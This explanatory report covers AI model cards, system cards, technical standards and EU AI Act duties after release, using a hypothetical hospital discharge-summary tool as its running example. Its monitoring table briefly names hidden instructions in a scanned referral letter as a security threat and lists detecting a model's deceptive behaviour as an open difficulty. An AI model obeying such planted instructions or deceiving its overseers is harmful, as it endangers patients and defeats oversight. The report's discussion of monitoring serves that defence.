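# Transparency tools and industry standards for AI models in use

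## What a transparency tool is and who uses it once a model is deployed

A transparency tool is a document, record or reporting channel through which the developer of an AI model tells other people about it. These tools are needed because most organisations that use AI models did not build them. A company trains a large language model (a program that has learned to produce text by processing a vast amount of it), and then banks, schools and software firms use it for tasks the company may never have tested. These users can learn something by trying the model out, but for the rest they depend on what the developer discloses: the model card or system card published at release, and later records of changes and reports on usage and incidents.

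Disclosure is narrower than documentation. *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, distinguishes between the two. A firm can document a system thoroughly without showing anyone the records, or publish an account that leaves out what its engineers wrote down.

### From the developer to the patient

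A hypothetical hospital group has six hospitals and a small informatics team. Before a patient goes home, a doctor must write a discharge summary, which describes the diagnosis, the treatment and the medicines the patient should now take. The group has built a tool to draft these summaries. It collects notes from the patient's record, adds standing instructions that the informatics team wrote, and sends everything to a language model that a cloud company runs on its own servers. The model returns a draft in seconds. The doctor corrects and signs it, and it goes to the patient and the patient's family doctor. The company that trained the model does not know the tool exists. The tool calls the model by an alias, a name that stays the same while the version behind it may change.

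There are five roles here, and they differ a good deal in what their holders can see and do.

| Role | In the example | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains the model and releases it or offers access | The company that trained the model | Training data, test results, known failures | The model, its built-in safeguards, its documents |
| Host: runs the model and sells access, whoever trained it | The cloud company | Which version is running, and with what settings | The version behind the alias, added filters, how far to compress the model to save computing |
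| Deployer: puts the model to work and answers for that use | The hospital group | Its own instructions, the notes it sends, the drafts, the doctors' corrections | The instructions, the notes that go in, the checks on what comes out, whether to use the tool at all |
| User: works with the output | The doctor | The draft and the patient | The wording, before signing |
| Affected person: lives with the result | The patient | The signed summary, perhaps without knowing that a model drafted it | Very little, beyond asking for a correction |

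One company can hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. The study also places cloud companies between hardware makers and model developers, as sellers of computing power. For the hospital, though, the cloud company sits between the developer and the ward. Lists of roles tend to blur this difference. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, groups suppliers of computing power, cloud services and data under "infrastructure provider". For disclosure, the host should be listed separately, because it can change what the hospital receives without the developer doing anything.

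The word "deployer" also has different meanings. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) use it for firms between the developer and the user that adapt a model for a particular purpose. They note that the EU's AI Act calls the developer of a system its "provider" and uses "deployer" for the organisation they call the user. Anyone reading a contract alongside a statute should check which meaning each one uses.

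According to the same group, knowledge about a model is spread along the chain, and nobody has all of it. Developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how people will use the models. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt the models in the settings where harm occurs. Users understand their own use best but may not know about a weakness found earlier in the chain.

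Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of risks doesn't pass downstream: a company may keep it private, most likely for commercial reasons; the company may not know that it has created a risk; or the risk may come from the combination of parts and appear only once someone puts the whole system to use. Publishing a document solves the first problem, but it can't pass on what nobody upstream knows, and it does little about risks from a combination the developer has never seen.

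*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) shows how a combination of components can go wrong even when no single component malfunctions. Its example is a support chatbot that a company offers its staff. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier labels the case a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply based on that label. The employee ends up with a formal report on file after a moment of stress.

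The hospital can have the same problem. Suppose a draft fails to mention that the ward stopped a patient's blood thinner. The fault could lie in the model, in a compressed copy of it that the host runs to save money, or in the team's instruction to keep summaries short. The tool may also never have fetched the relevant note. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) assigns the standing instructions, known as the system prompt, to integrators, the people who build a model into a program, along with other settings. The model developer's documents will not cover those instructions. Publishing the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, would not show where the fault lay either. Neumann and Singh observe that the software around an open model can remain as opaque as it was.

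### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Of the three basic documents, a datasheet describes data, a model card describes one trained model, and a system card describes a whole deployed system, meaning the model together with its safeguards, instructions, tools and settings.

In electronics, every component, however simple, comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for each dataset used to train and test models. It would explain why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and what it is suitable for.

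Model cards followed within the year. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. The background included a series of failures that came to light only after companies had put their models to use. Commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and her later work with colleagues showed that such systems made a disproportionate number of errors on darker-skinned women. The paper proposed that every released model come with a one-to-two-page record of its intended uses, its test results broken down by group, and its caveats. It gave two worked examples, a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. The intended readers ranged from engineers and policymakers to the people a model affects,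 who might use the card "to pursue remedies".

Two pages can describe a smile detector, which does one thing. A language model that drafts discharge summaries, writes software and answers questions about tax is harder to describe briefly, and its behaviour depends heavily on the system around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), from the software company Red Hat, compares the model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go anywhere. The paper credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises at the level of the system, so a model card alone misses it. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, quotes Meta's own example of an image classifier that does one job in a system that flags harmful posts and a different one in a system that recommends posts.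 Meta later published 22 system cards explaining to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank and recommend content.

Frontier AI companies adopted the name for much larger documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages and reports evaluations in seven areas, among them cyber capabilities, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and the model's possible welfare. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) opens with a change log, then covers the company's internal use of the models and assesses at length their biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities and the safeguards against misuse.

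Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 recent model and system cards for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* and counted roughly 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words each, or two hours of steady reading. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, part of a series that reviews each new card in detail, puts that card at 319 pages, and even its reviewer admits to skipping parts.

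A system-level view is useful because products built on the same model can behave differently. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can get Mythos with some of those safeguards relaxed. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for their November successors. A model card in the strict sense would cover both products in one document and leave out the difference in safeguards. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, the company's own chat site, because of safety instructions in the site's system prompt. A hospital that writes its own system prompt may not get the same benefit.

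But much of a frontier system card addresses the developer's question of whether the model is safe enough to release, and under what restrictions. The hospital group wants to know how often a draft will omit a medicine. The September card has about two pages on healthcare, which report scores on two general benchmarks. This doesn't make the card a worse account of catastrophic risk, but a deployer can have 200 pages of disclosure and still lack the figure it needs.

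The title of a transparency document is a poor guide to its contents. Google publishes model cards for its Gemini models along with separate safety documents, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that Sidhpurwala and colleagues regard as system cards under another name.

### Explanations and model internals

People also use "transparency" to mean an explanation of a single output, which no card provides. A doctor might ask the model why a draft left out the blood thinner and get a fluent answer, but Reed and colleagues warn that such an explanation need not have any connection with the truth. Disclosure can instead describe how the tool performs across many cases. A developer, or the hospital itself, can report how often drafts omit a medicine across a thousand cases. That figure helps people decide whether to use the tool, though it doesn't explain why one draft failed.

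The other is the study of a model's internals, in which researchers examine the network's weights and activity to work out how it produces its outputs. This is usually called interpretability, though Partnership on AI's *Research Themes on Documentation for Transparency* repeats the researcher Zachary Lipton's warning that the word has no agreed meaning, and itself uses the word to cover after-the-fact explanations in plain language. Developers can include findings about internals in a disclosure. Anthropic's September card has a section on them, as a check on how far to trust the company's own alignment assessment. The hospital can't practically do such a study on a model it reaches through a host, and would depend on the developer to publish the result.

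### What gives a standard its force

A standard is a written statement of how to do something, or how well to do it, that is specific enough for different organisations to follow and for someone else to check that they have. The consequences of ignoring an AI standard vary widely from one document to another.

Standards bodies publish technical standards. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets them. Adopting a standard is voluntary unless a customer's contract or a law requires it. A voluntary framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, provides guidance from which organisations can choose what suits them, and it offers no certification. A law such as the EU AI Act creates duties and sets penalties for neglecting them. The Act also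 lets the European Commission write separate common specifications, which give technical detail on how companies are to meet their obligations.

Companies also make commitments of their own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, commits it to testing its models against certain thresholds and publishing the results. Anthropic wrote this policy and can change it. The company also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The same system card is used for both frameworks, so a reader who wants to know whether a given table will still be there next year has to find out which framework required it.

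When NTIA surveyed the field in March 2024, developers were releasing model cards voluntarily, and several cited the 2018 model card paper as their template. Nobody was required to follow it, and the cards varied too much to compare. Meta broke down the training data of its first LLaMA model by source, including the 4.5% that came from the code-sharing site GitHub, but described the data for LLaMA 2 only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". NTIA complained that readers could not tell whether a gap in such a document reflected a decision by executives or a feature of the system.

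### How disclosure could reduce harm

Suppose the model behind the discharge tool tends to make mistakes about which medicines have been stopped when a patient's notes are long. Six things have to happen in order for a document to protect a patient from those mistakes.

The information has to exist, which means the developer or someone else has tested for this problem and found it. It then has to reach the right person, probably whoever is responsible for clinical safety at the hospital group, and that person may deal only with the host. Winecoff and Bogen note that when developer and deployer are different organisations, the deployer's team usually finds it difficult or impossible to talk to the people who built the model, so the document has to be clear without their help. The reader has to work out what a score on a test of long documents means for the risk of missed blood thinners. The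 warning also has to change a decision, and the safety lead may understand it perfectly but carry on because the contract is signed and the doctors like the tool. That decision has to change a safeguard, for example by adding an automatic comparison of each draft with the medication list. Another reminder to read carefully might not help much. Finally, the safeguard has to reduce harm, and doctors will learn to click past the comparison if it flags half of all drafts.

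Each link can fail independently, so their success rates multiply. If each of the six links held 80% of the time, the whole chain would hold about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). These figures are only illustrative, but they show why good writing, which mostly improves the third link, is not enough by itself.

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should publish information to help particular readers make particular decisions. Some of these readers care about the model, some about the system it runs in, and some about the corporation. For example, an investor needs to know who on the board answers for risk, while a hospital's safety lead needs to know about the version of the model that the host is serving today.

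Documentation can also influence the people who write it. Winecoff and Bogen think documentation might improve governance in four ways, only one of which is informing those downstream. The others are getting teams to talk to each other, prompting developers to think about ethics, and reinforcing good practice in general. They acknowledge that direct evidence is limited, since only eight of the 37 documentation frameworks they reviewed came with any empirical support. Still, the mechanism is plausible. A developer that expects to publish an omission rate has a reason to lower it first, which benefits patients even if nobody at the hospital reads the document.

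## How standards for a model in use differ from standards for developing one

Development-stage standards cover how an organisation designs, trains, tests and approves a model before release. In-use standards require people to monitor the model while it is running, keep logs, update its documents, report incidents and, if necessary, withdraw it. For example, an omission rate that a developer measures before release describes one version of a model on one set of test cases, but the hospital group needs to know how often drafts omit a medicine this month, on its own wards, with whatever version the host now serves.

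| | Development-stage standard | In-use standard |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model, or a system under test conditions | The system in its setting, with its current settings, data and users |
| Timing | Before release, and again before a major new version | For as long as the system runs |
| Evidence | Test results, records of training data, design reviews | Logs, sampled outputs, users' corrections, complaints, incidents |
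| Responsibility | Mainly the developer, plus the deployer for whatever it builds on top | Mainly the deployer, plus the host and developer for what only they can see or change |
| Trigger for action | A test result outside a limit set in advance | A new version, a change in the data or the use, a run of complaints, an incident |
| Consequence of failure | No release, or release with restrictions | Repair, return to an earlier version, narrower use, or withdrawal |

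The two kinds of standards cover different objects because much of the risk arises outside the model, which is also why companies write system cards. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts when equipment will fail. The risk depends on how operators read the prediction and how false alarms affect their trust, and a laboratory test captures very little of this.

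In the same paper, Bisconti and Galisai argue that one evaluation at launch is not enough, because developers keep updating models and the data the models receive keeps changing. Since constantly repeating the full evaluation would cost too much, they want standards to specify what software can monitor continuously, what needs a structured test at intervals, and which changes require a formal reassessment. For the discharge tool, software could flag any draft that lists no medicines, doctors could review a sample every month, and a new model version could trigger full testing.

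Evidence from use is also harder to interpret than test results, because test cases come with correct answers and log entries do not. A log entry records what the model wrote, but someone has to check the patient's notes to find out whether it was true. Complaints come only from people who noticed an error and took the trouble to write.

Acting on a failure is also more disruptive when a model is in use. Blocking a release delays a product that nobody depends on yet. Once six hospitals rely on the tool, switching it off means that doctors write every summary by hand from that afternoon, so the group needs to plan for this in advance.

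### What the technical standards cover

Few published standards fall entirely in one column of the table, so anyone choosing between them has to read them clause by clause and pay attention to the verbs. Bisconti and Galisai explain that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), commonly known as ISO/IEC 42001, applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products, so the developer, the host and the hospital could each seek a certificate. Its annex of controls covers both development and use, including testing before deployment, operation and monitoring, event logs, and a channel for outsiders to report harm. An organisation may omit a control if it justifies the choice. The certificate covers the management system, so an auditor checks that the hospital has a monitoring process and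 follows it, but does not certify that the drafts are accurate.

ISO/IEC 5338, also from 2023, describes the processes in an AI system's life from first idea to retirement. It adapts older standards for software and systems engineering. One of its additions is continuous validation, which means repeatedly checking that a running model still performs well enough. The organisation has to decide what level of performance is acceptable.

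A taxonomy of information is closer to a checklist than a procedure. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), or ISO/IEC 12792, came out in November 2025 and costs 181 Swiss francs. It lists and defines the kinds of information that people may need about an AI system. In the final draft that ISO/IEC circulated in May 2025, the list has four levels: the social and environmental context, the system, the model and the dataset. A hospital could use it to find gaps in a system card at any time, before or after launch. It offers less help with change. The draft's introduction mentions data drift (a change in the inputs a model receives) and concept drift (a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs), but says that the document does not analyse them in detail.

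Logging belongs more clearly to the period of use. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 on which national standards bodies voted between November 2025 and February 2026. (CEN and CENELEC are the European standards organisations, which often adopt ISO and IEC texts.) The draft lists three sources of events that should trigger a log entry: ordinary operation (software errors, unusual inputs and user requests), automated monitoring (detection of an attack, unwanted bias or drift) and human oversight (interventions and audits). According to the introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", which is a good argument for treating logging as an in-use task even though engineers have to build it in beforehand.

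The draft's requirements are looser than its subject suggests. Log entries "should" carry a timestamp, and organisations "shall" log relevant inputs and outputs at a frequency that is technically feasible and lets them manage the risk. The system's documentation must recommend how often to monitor, but whoever writes it chooses the frequency. A European companion, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate clauses on events for the provider's monitoring and events that help deployers with theirs. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that neither text was finished, with the international one at final draft and the European one at public enquiry.

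In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written to support the EU's AI Act. The standard covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), so a provider that follows it can claim a presumption of meeting the legal duties it covers. Its layout helps distinguish standards for development from standards for use. In the October 2025 draft that CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces, clause 8 covers design, development, verification and data, while clause 9 covers monitoring, suppliers, changes to the system, serious incidents and failures to meet requirements.

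The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, divides AI risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" the system's purpose and context, "measure" the tests and metrics, and "manage" what the organisation does about the risks it has found. The manage function applies both before and after release. It begins with a decision on whether development or deployment should go ahead. Later parts call for a way to switch off a system that departs from its intended use, regular monitoring of pre-trained models, and a post-deployment plan that covers users' feedback, appeals, incident response, changes and decommissioning. These topics would make good headings for the hospital's own plan.

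All of these documents are hard to apply to a general-purpose model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that existing AI risk standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrow systems like the smile detector. Deployers invent many of a general-purpose model's uses after its release, so more of the work has to happen then. The paper leaves monitoring and review out of its survey of open problems to keep the scope manageable.

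### The discharge tool under both kinds of standard

Suppose the hospital group prepares carefully before launch (the figures here are invented). The informatics team runs the tool on 500 past discharges and asks doctors to compare the drafts with the notes. Ten drafts, or 2%, leave out something important about a medicine. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1% to 3.6%, which is under the 4% limit the group set in advance. The team has also read the developer's system card, written down the intended use, listed the hazards and told doctors to check the medicines before signing. An auditor checking this work against the development clauses of EN 18286 would find little to object to.

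Four months later the host puts a newer version of the model behind the alias. The new version writes more concisely, and the omission rate rises to 6%. Nobody at the hospital notices. The logs record when each draft came back and how long it was, but not which version wrote it. The dashboard shows a fast service with no downtime. Doctors put most of the missing medicines back by hand, and the tool doesn't save their edits. Two family doctors complain to a patient relations office whose staff have never heard of the tool. Even if the informatics team heard about the problem, nobody has decided what omission rate would justify switching the tool off, or who could give the order.

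The launch paperwork still describes the launch accurately, but as a system in use, the tool fails on nearly every row of the table. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that log formats include the model's identity and version, a field that would have shown the change on the day it happened. Clause 9 of EN 18286 has headings for suppliers, changes and monitoring, and the hospital has nothing to put under them. The NIST framework calls for a working means of deactivation and someone responsible for it.

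The obvious repair is a monthly review of drafts, but an instruction to "monitor" leaves the number of drafts and the threshold for an alarm undecided. Suppose doctors check 50 drafts a month and raise an alarm if three or more have an omission. While the true rate is 2%, they will raise a false alarm in about 8% of months. If it rises to 6%, they will catch the problem in only 58% of months. Checking 200 drafts and raising the alarm at eight or more catches it in 92% of months and gives a false alarm in 5%, but at 15 minutes a draft, this takes 50 hours of doctors' time every month. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework specifies which plan the group should choose, so a hospital could adopt the weaker one and still correctly describe itself as monitoring its AI.

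### What practitioners told NIST about monitoring

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation looked for the missing methods and reported its findings in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, mostly lists what people who monitor AI systems cannot yet do.

The team started from 23 papers and a draft set of categories, and also used three language models to suggest categories. It then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 invited experts from universities, companies and civil society, and the largest had 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. Those figures add up to 216, but the report gives a total of more than 250. The reading list grew to 87 papers, with a cutoff in June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements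 by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers into the same scheme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations from participants come from notes and are only nearly verbatim.

Six categories of monitoring came out of this. The hospital examples below are additions.

| Category | Question | At the hospital | Difficulties that Rao and colleagues list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of drafts that omit a medicine | Setting baselines and alarm thresholds, detecting drift, a shortage of correct answers to compare with |
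| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Failed requests, slow drafts | Logs scattered across many components, costs beyond computing |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and is its output good? | Whether doctors still read a draft before they sign it | Little research on how people and systems change each other, the burden of collecting feedback |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Hidden instructions in a scanned referral letter | Detecting deceptive behaviour by a model |
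| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and policies? | Whether the use stays within the developer's acceptable use policy | Little tracking of violations, a complicated and changing set of rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether summaries serve some groups of patients worse across the region | No settled measures of benefit, harm spread thinly over many people |

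A larger share of the workshop comments concerned human factors, while the papers leaned more towards security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored. The hospital case makes this plausible, because the group's main safeguard is a tired doctor reading carefully, and logs of model outputs don't show whether the doctor is doing so.

Participants also wanted different kinds of help with functionality and compliance. For functionality, they seemed less troubled by what to measure than by how to measure it. The hospital is in this position, since everyone there agrees that omitted medicines matter. For compliance, participants were mostly unsure what they were supposed to check.

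Some problems affect all six categories, the most basic being the lack of trusted guidelines for methods and tools. One participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others said it was often unclear what to monitor or how to respond to an anomaly. Metrics that suit one use often don't suit another, which makes shared tools hard to build. Monitoring can also intrude on privacy. A hospital's logs, for example, would be full of patients' records.

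Information also moves poorly between companies. Participants asked when a firm should report a problem to its supplier and when to its customers. They described third-party applications whose handling of data they couldn't see, and staff who used AI tools through personal accounts. Vendors released new features faster than customers could work out how to monitor them, and nobody was sure how to keep the documentation up to date.

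Money and incentives make this worse. Customers have to want monitoring enough to pay for it, and a company has little reason to publicise its own incidents. Qualified staff are also scarce, and one participant described waiting months for approval of studies that were exempt from the rules on human subjects. The workshops left open basic questions about who should monitor, how often ("Does continuous really mean continuous?" one participant asked), and who has to fix what monitoring finds.

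Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods ranging from field studies, which observe a system in real use, to incident monitoring. Rao and colleagues document these requests but do not try to answer them. In its announcement, *New Report*, NIST invites comments while it evaluates how best to support practitioners.

The organisers asked participants for gaps, barriers and concerns, so the length of the inventory is unsurprising, and it does not measure how common or harmful each one is. At the largest workshop, where people could pick several roles, about 84 identified themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors. The report also covers material only up to mid-2025, and tools have improved since. Still, it is good evidence that informed people, some of whom do this for a living, could not identify an agreed method.

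### Whether the distinction is artificial

Someone who drafts standards might object that this argument separates development from use when the two belong together. ISO/IEC 5338 covers a system from inception to retirement. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 gives about nine pages to operation and about seven to development, so it does not appear to neglect operation. Separate standards could do harm if the people who test a model came to regard everything after launch as another department's responsibility. Rao and colleagues themselves want findings from use to inform both design and the tests before the next release.

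This objection is right about scope, but the general standards are imprecise. They require an organisation to monitor but let it choose the method and the threshold. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from May, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Activities before and after a product reaches the market together take up about three of its 32 pages of requirements.

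But that draft also leaves the threshold for release open, so numbers are missing before release as well as during use. Bisconti and Galisai think a general standard could not set them at either stage, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the families of tests and that profiles for each sector add the limits. A profile for clinical triage, for instance, could set a minimum sensitivity (the share of urgent cases the system catches) and a minimum specificity (the share of non-urgent cases it does not flag as urgent). It could also require that the system's stated confidence match its actual accuracy across groups of patients. These limits could apply before release and every month afterwards. Bisconti and Galisai also call evaluation practices immature in general, and Rao and colleagues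 did not compare monitoring with testing before release. The claim that in-use methods are the least specified part is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured it.

Before release, a team can assemble cases with known answers, choose how many to run, and run them again if the result is unclear. After release, somebody has to pay every month to establish the right answers, and decide under time pressure whether three bad drafts are a trend. A life-cycle standard can cover both jobs without making the second any easier. A deployer can therefore learn very little about the tool on the ward from a supplier's statement that it complies with ISO/IEC 42001. Until a sector profile exists, the hospital group has to decide for itself which omissions to count, how many drafts to check, and what number triggers an alarm, and it has to name the person who can switch the tool off.

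## What laws and official codes require after release

Legislators have mostly settled who must monitor a model after release, whom they must warn, and how many days they have to do so, but the law doesn't set the hospital group's alarm threshold either. The EU's AI Act contains the fullest set of monitoring and warning duties, though most do not apply yet.

The Act has two tracks. The first regulates AI systems by their use and classes certain uses as "high-risk", in areas listed in an annex, such as hiring, credit, education and policing. An AI system also counts as high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. The second track regulates general-purpose models, whatever people build on them. A language model and a product built on it can therefore fall under different rules, with different dates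 and authorities.

### High-risk systems in the EU

Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The table lists the main duties that matter once a system is in use. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the Act's wording after the July 2026 amendments.

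| Duty | Who bears it | What they produce | For whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Purpose, expected accuracy, known risks, oversight and maintenance | Deployers | Delivered with the system |
| Corrective action (Article 20) | Provider | A repair, withdrawal or recall, and a notice | Deployers and distributors, plus authorities if there is a risk | Immediately |
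| Use and oversight (Article 26) | Deployer | Monitoring, warnings, and logs kept for at least six months | The provider, plus authorities if there is a risk or serious incident | Throughout use |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | A plan, and analysis of data from use | Authorities, as part of the technical documentation | Throughout the system's life |
| Serious-incident report (Article 73) | Provider | A report, an investigation and corrective action | The national market surveillance authority | Within 15 days, sooner for some incidents |

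Article 13 nearly requires the figure that the hospital could not find in a 200-page system card. The instructions must state the accuracy that the provider tested and that a deployer can expect, the metric used, and any foreseeable circumstances that might lower that accuracy. They must also cover software updates, explain how to collect and read the logs, and list any changes to the system that the provider has already planned.

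A deployer's duties under Article 26 depend heavily on the system's instructions. The deployer must follow them, assign oversight to competent people, and monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". Instructions to check 200 drafts a month give a hospital a clear duty, but instructions to remain vigilant require hardly anything specific, and an inspector would struggle to show that the hospital had failed to follow them.

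Deployers also supply data for the provider's monitoring. Article 72 requires a provider to collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's life, and deployers hold much of that data. The Act originally required the European Commission to write a binding template for the monitoring plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, so that each provider can fit the plan to its own organisation. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027.

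Incident reporting has the firmest deadlines. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit falls to ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could obscure the cause, which could rule out changing the settings to see whether the fault goes away.

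### What the Omnibus postponed

The Omnibus delayed the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its recitals cite late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, which makes it narrower than most summaries suggest. Articles 13, 20 and 26 are in that chapter, but Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incidents, are in Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are also in Chapter III, so they don't apply yet. Most likely, the monitoring and reporting duties are in force but cover no systems until December 2027, though a cautious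 provider may not want to rely on that reading.

Such a provider also has no final guidance on incidents. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft for consultation on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus had passed.

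A high-risk system already in service when the new rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Once one unit is lawfully on the market, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Companies therefore have a reason to launch systems before the rules apply and to describe later updates as minor.

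The start dates for other duties did not change. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns against treating the law as a general pause, because most of the rules on telling people they are dealing with an AI system and on labelling deepfakes have applied since August.

### Whether the discharge tool is high-risk

The hospital group is both provider and deployer under the Act because it built the tool and runs it under its own name. If the tool were high-risk, the informatics team would have to write the instructions for use, and the wards would have to follow them.

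But the tool may not be high-risk. The annex of uses includes emergency triage of patients but not hospital paperwork, so the tool could qualify only through medical device law. The group could argue that software that condenses a record for a doctor to check is an administrative aid. The Omnibus lends this some support, since systems used solely for assistance, efficiency or convenience no longer count as safety components, but a system whose failure would endanger health still counts. Leaving the blood thinner out of a draft fits that exception fairly well, though this matters only if the tool is part of a product that device law already covers.

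If the tool falls outside, none of the duties in the table applies, even if it makes the same error with the same patient. If it falls inside as a medical device, the rules apply from August 2028, and Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries. Someone at the hospital has to record which case applies, and why, before anyone starts on templates.

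The answer also affects what the hospital can ask of its suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must have a written agreement on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The European Union's Omnibus also specifies that when someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. Reed and colleagues found that these are not passed down the supply chain. The original provider is exempt, however, if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in an acceptable use policy might be enough, so the hospital has reason to look for one before signing.

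### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The company that trained the model has its own duties, whatever the status of the tool. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, as the law firm CMS notes, and the Omnibus did not change them. The Commission's power to fine model providers began a year later, according to the timetable in *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* on ai-act-law.eu. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

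The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to show companies how they could comply. Signatories can rely on the code as evidence of compliance, but they don't get the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard such as EN 18286.

The code's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form. Each item on the form is marked for one or more of three recipients: the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), national authorities, and "downstream providers", which build AI systems on the model. The hospital group is a downstream provider, so it should receive the model's name, version and release date, the types and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the acceptable use policy, the intended uses, the technical requirements for integration, and a general description of the training data. Regulators can request more, including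 details of the architecture and the computing power and energy used in training.

Signatories must give downstream providers their part of the form without being asked, and should normally answer requests for further information within 14 days. They must update the form when relevant details change, including for new versions of the same model, and keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release. A deployer could use these records to work out which model was behind an alias last March, if it knew which version the host was serving.

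The form records what the model is and how to connect to it, but has no field for the model's error rate. The high-risk rules require an accuracy figure for the finished system, but the rules for models don't require one for the model itself, so the hospital has to produce its own.

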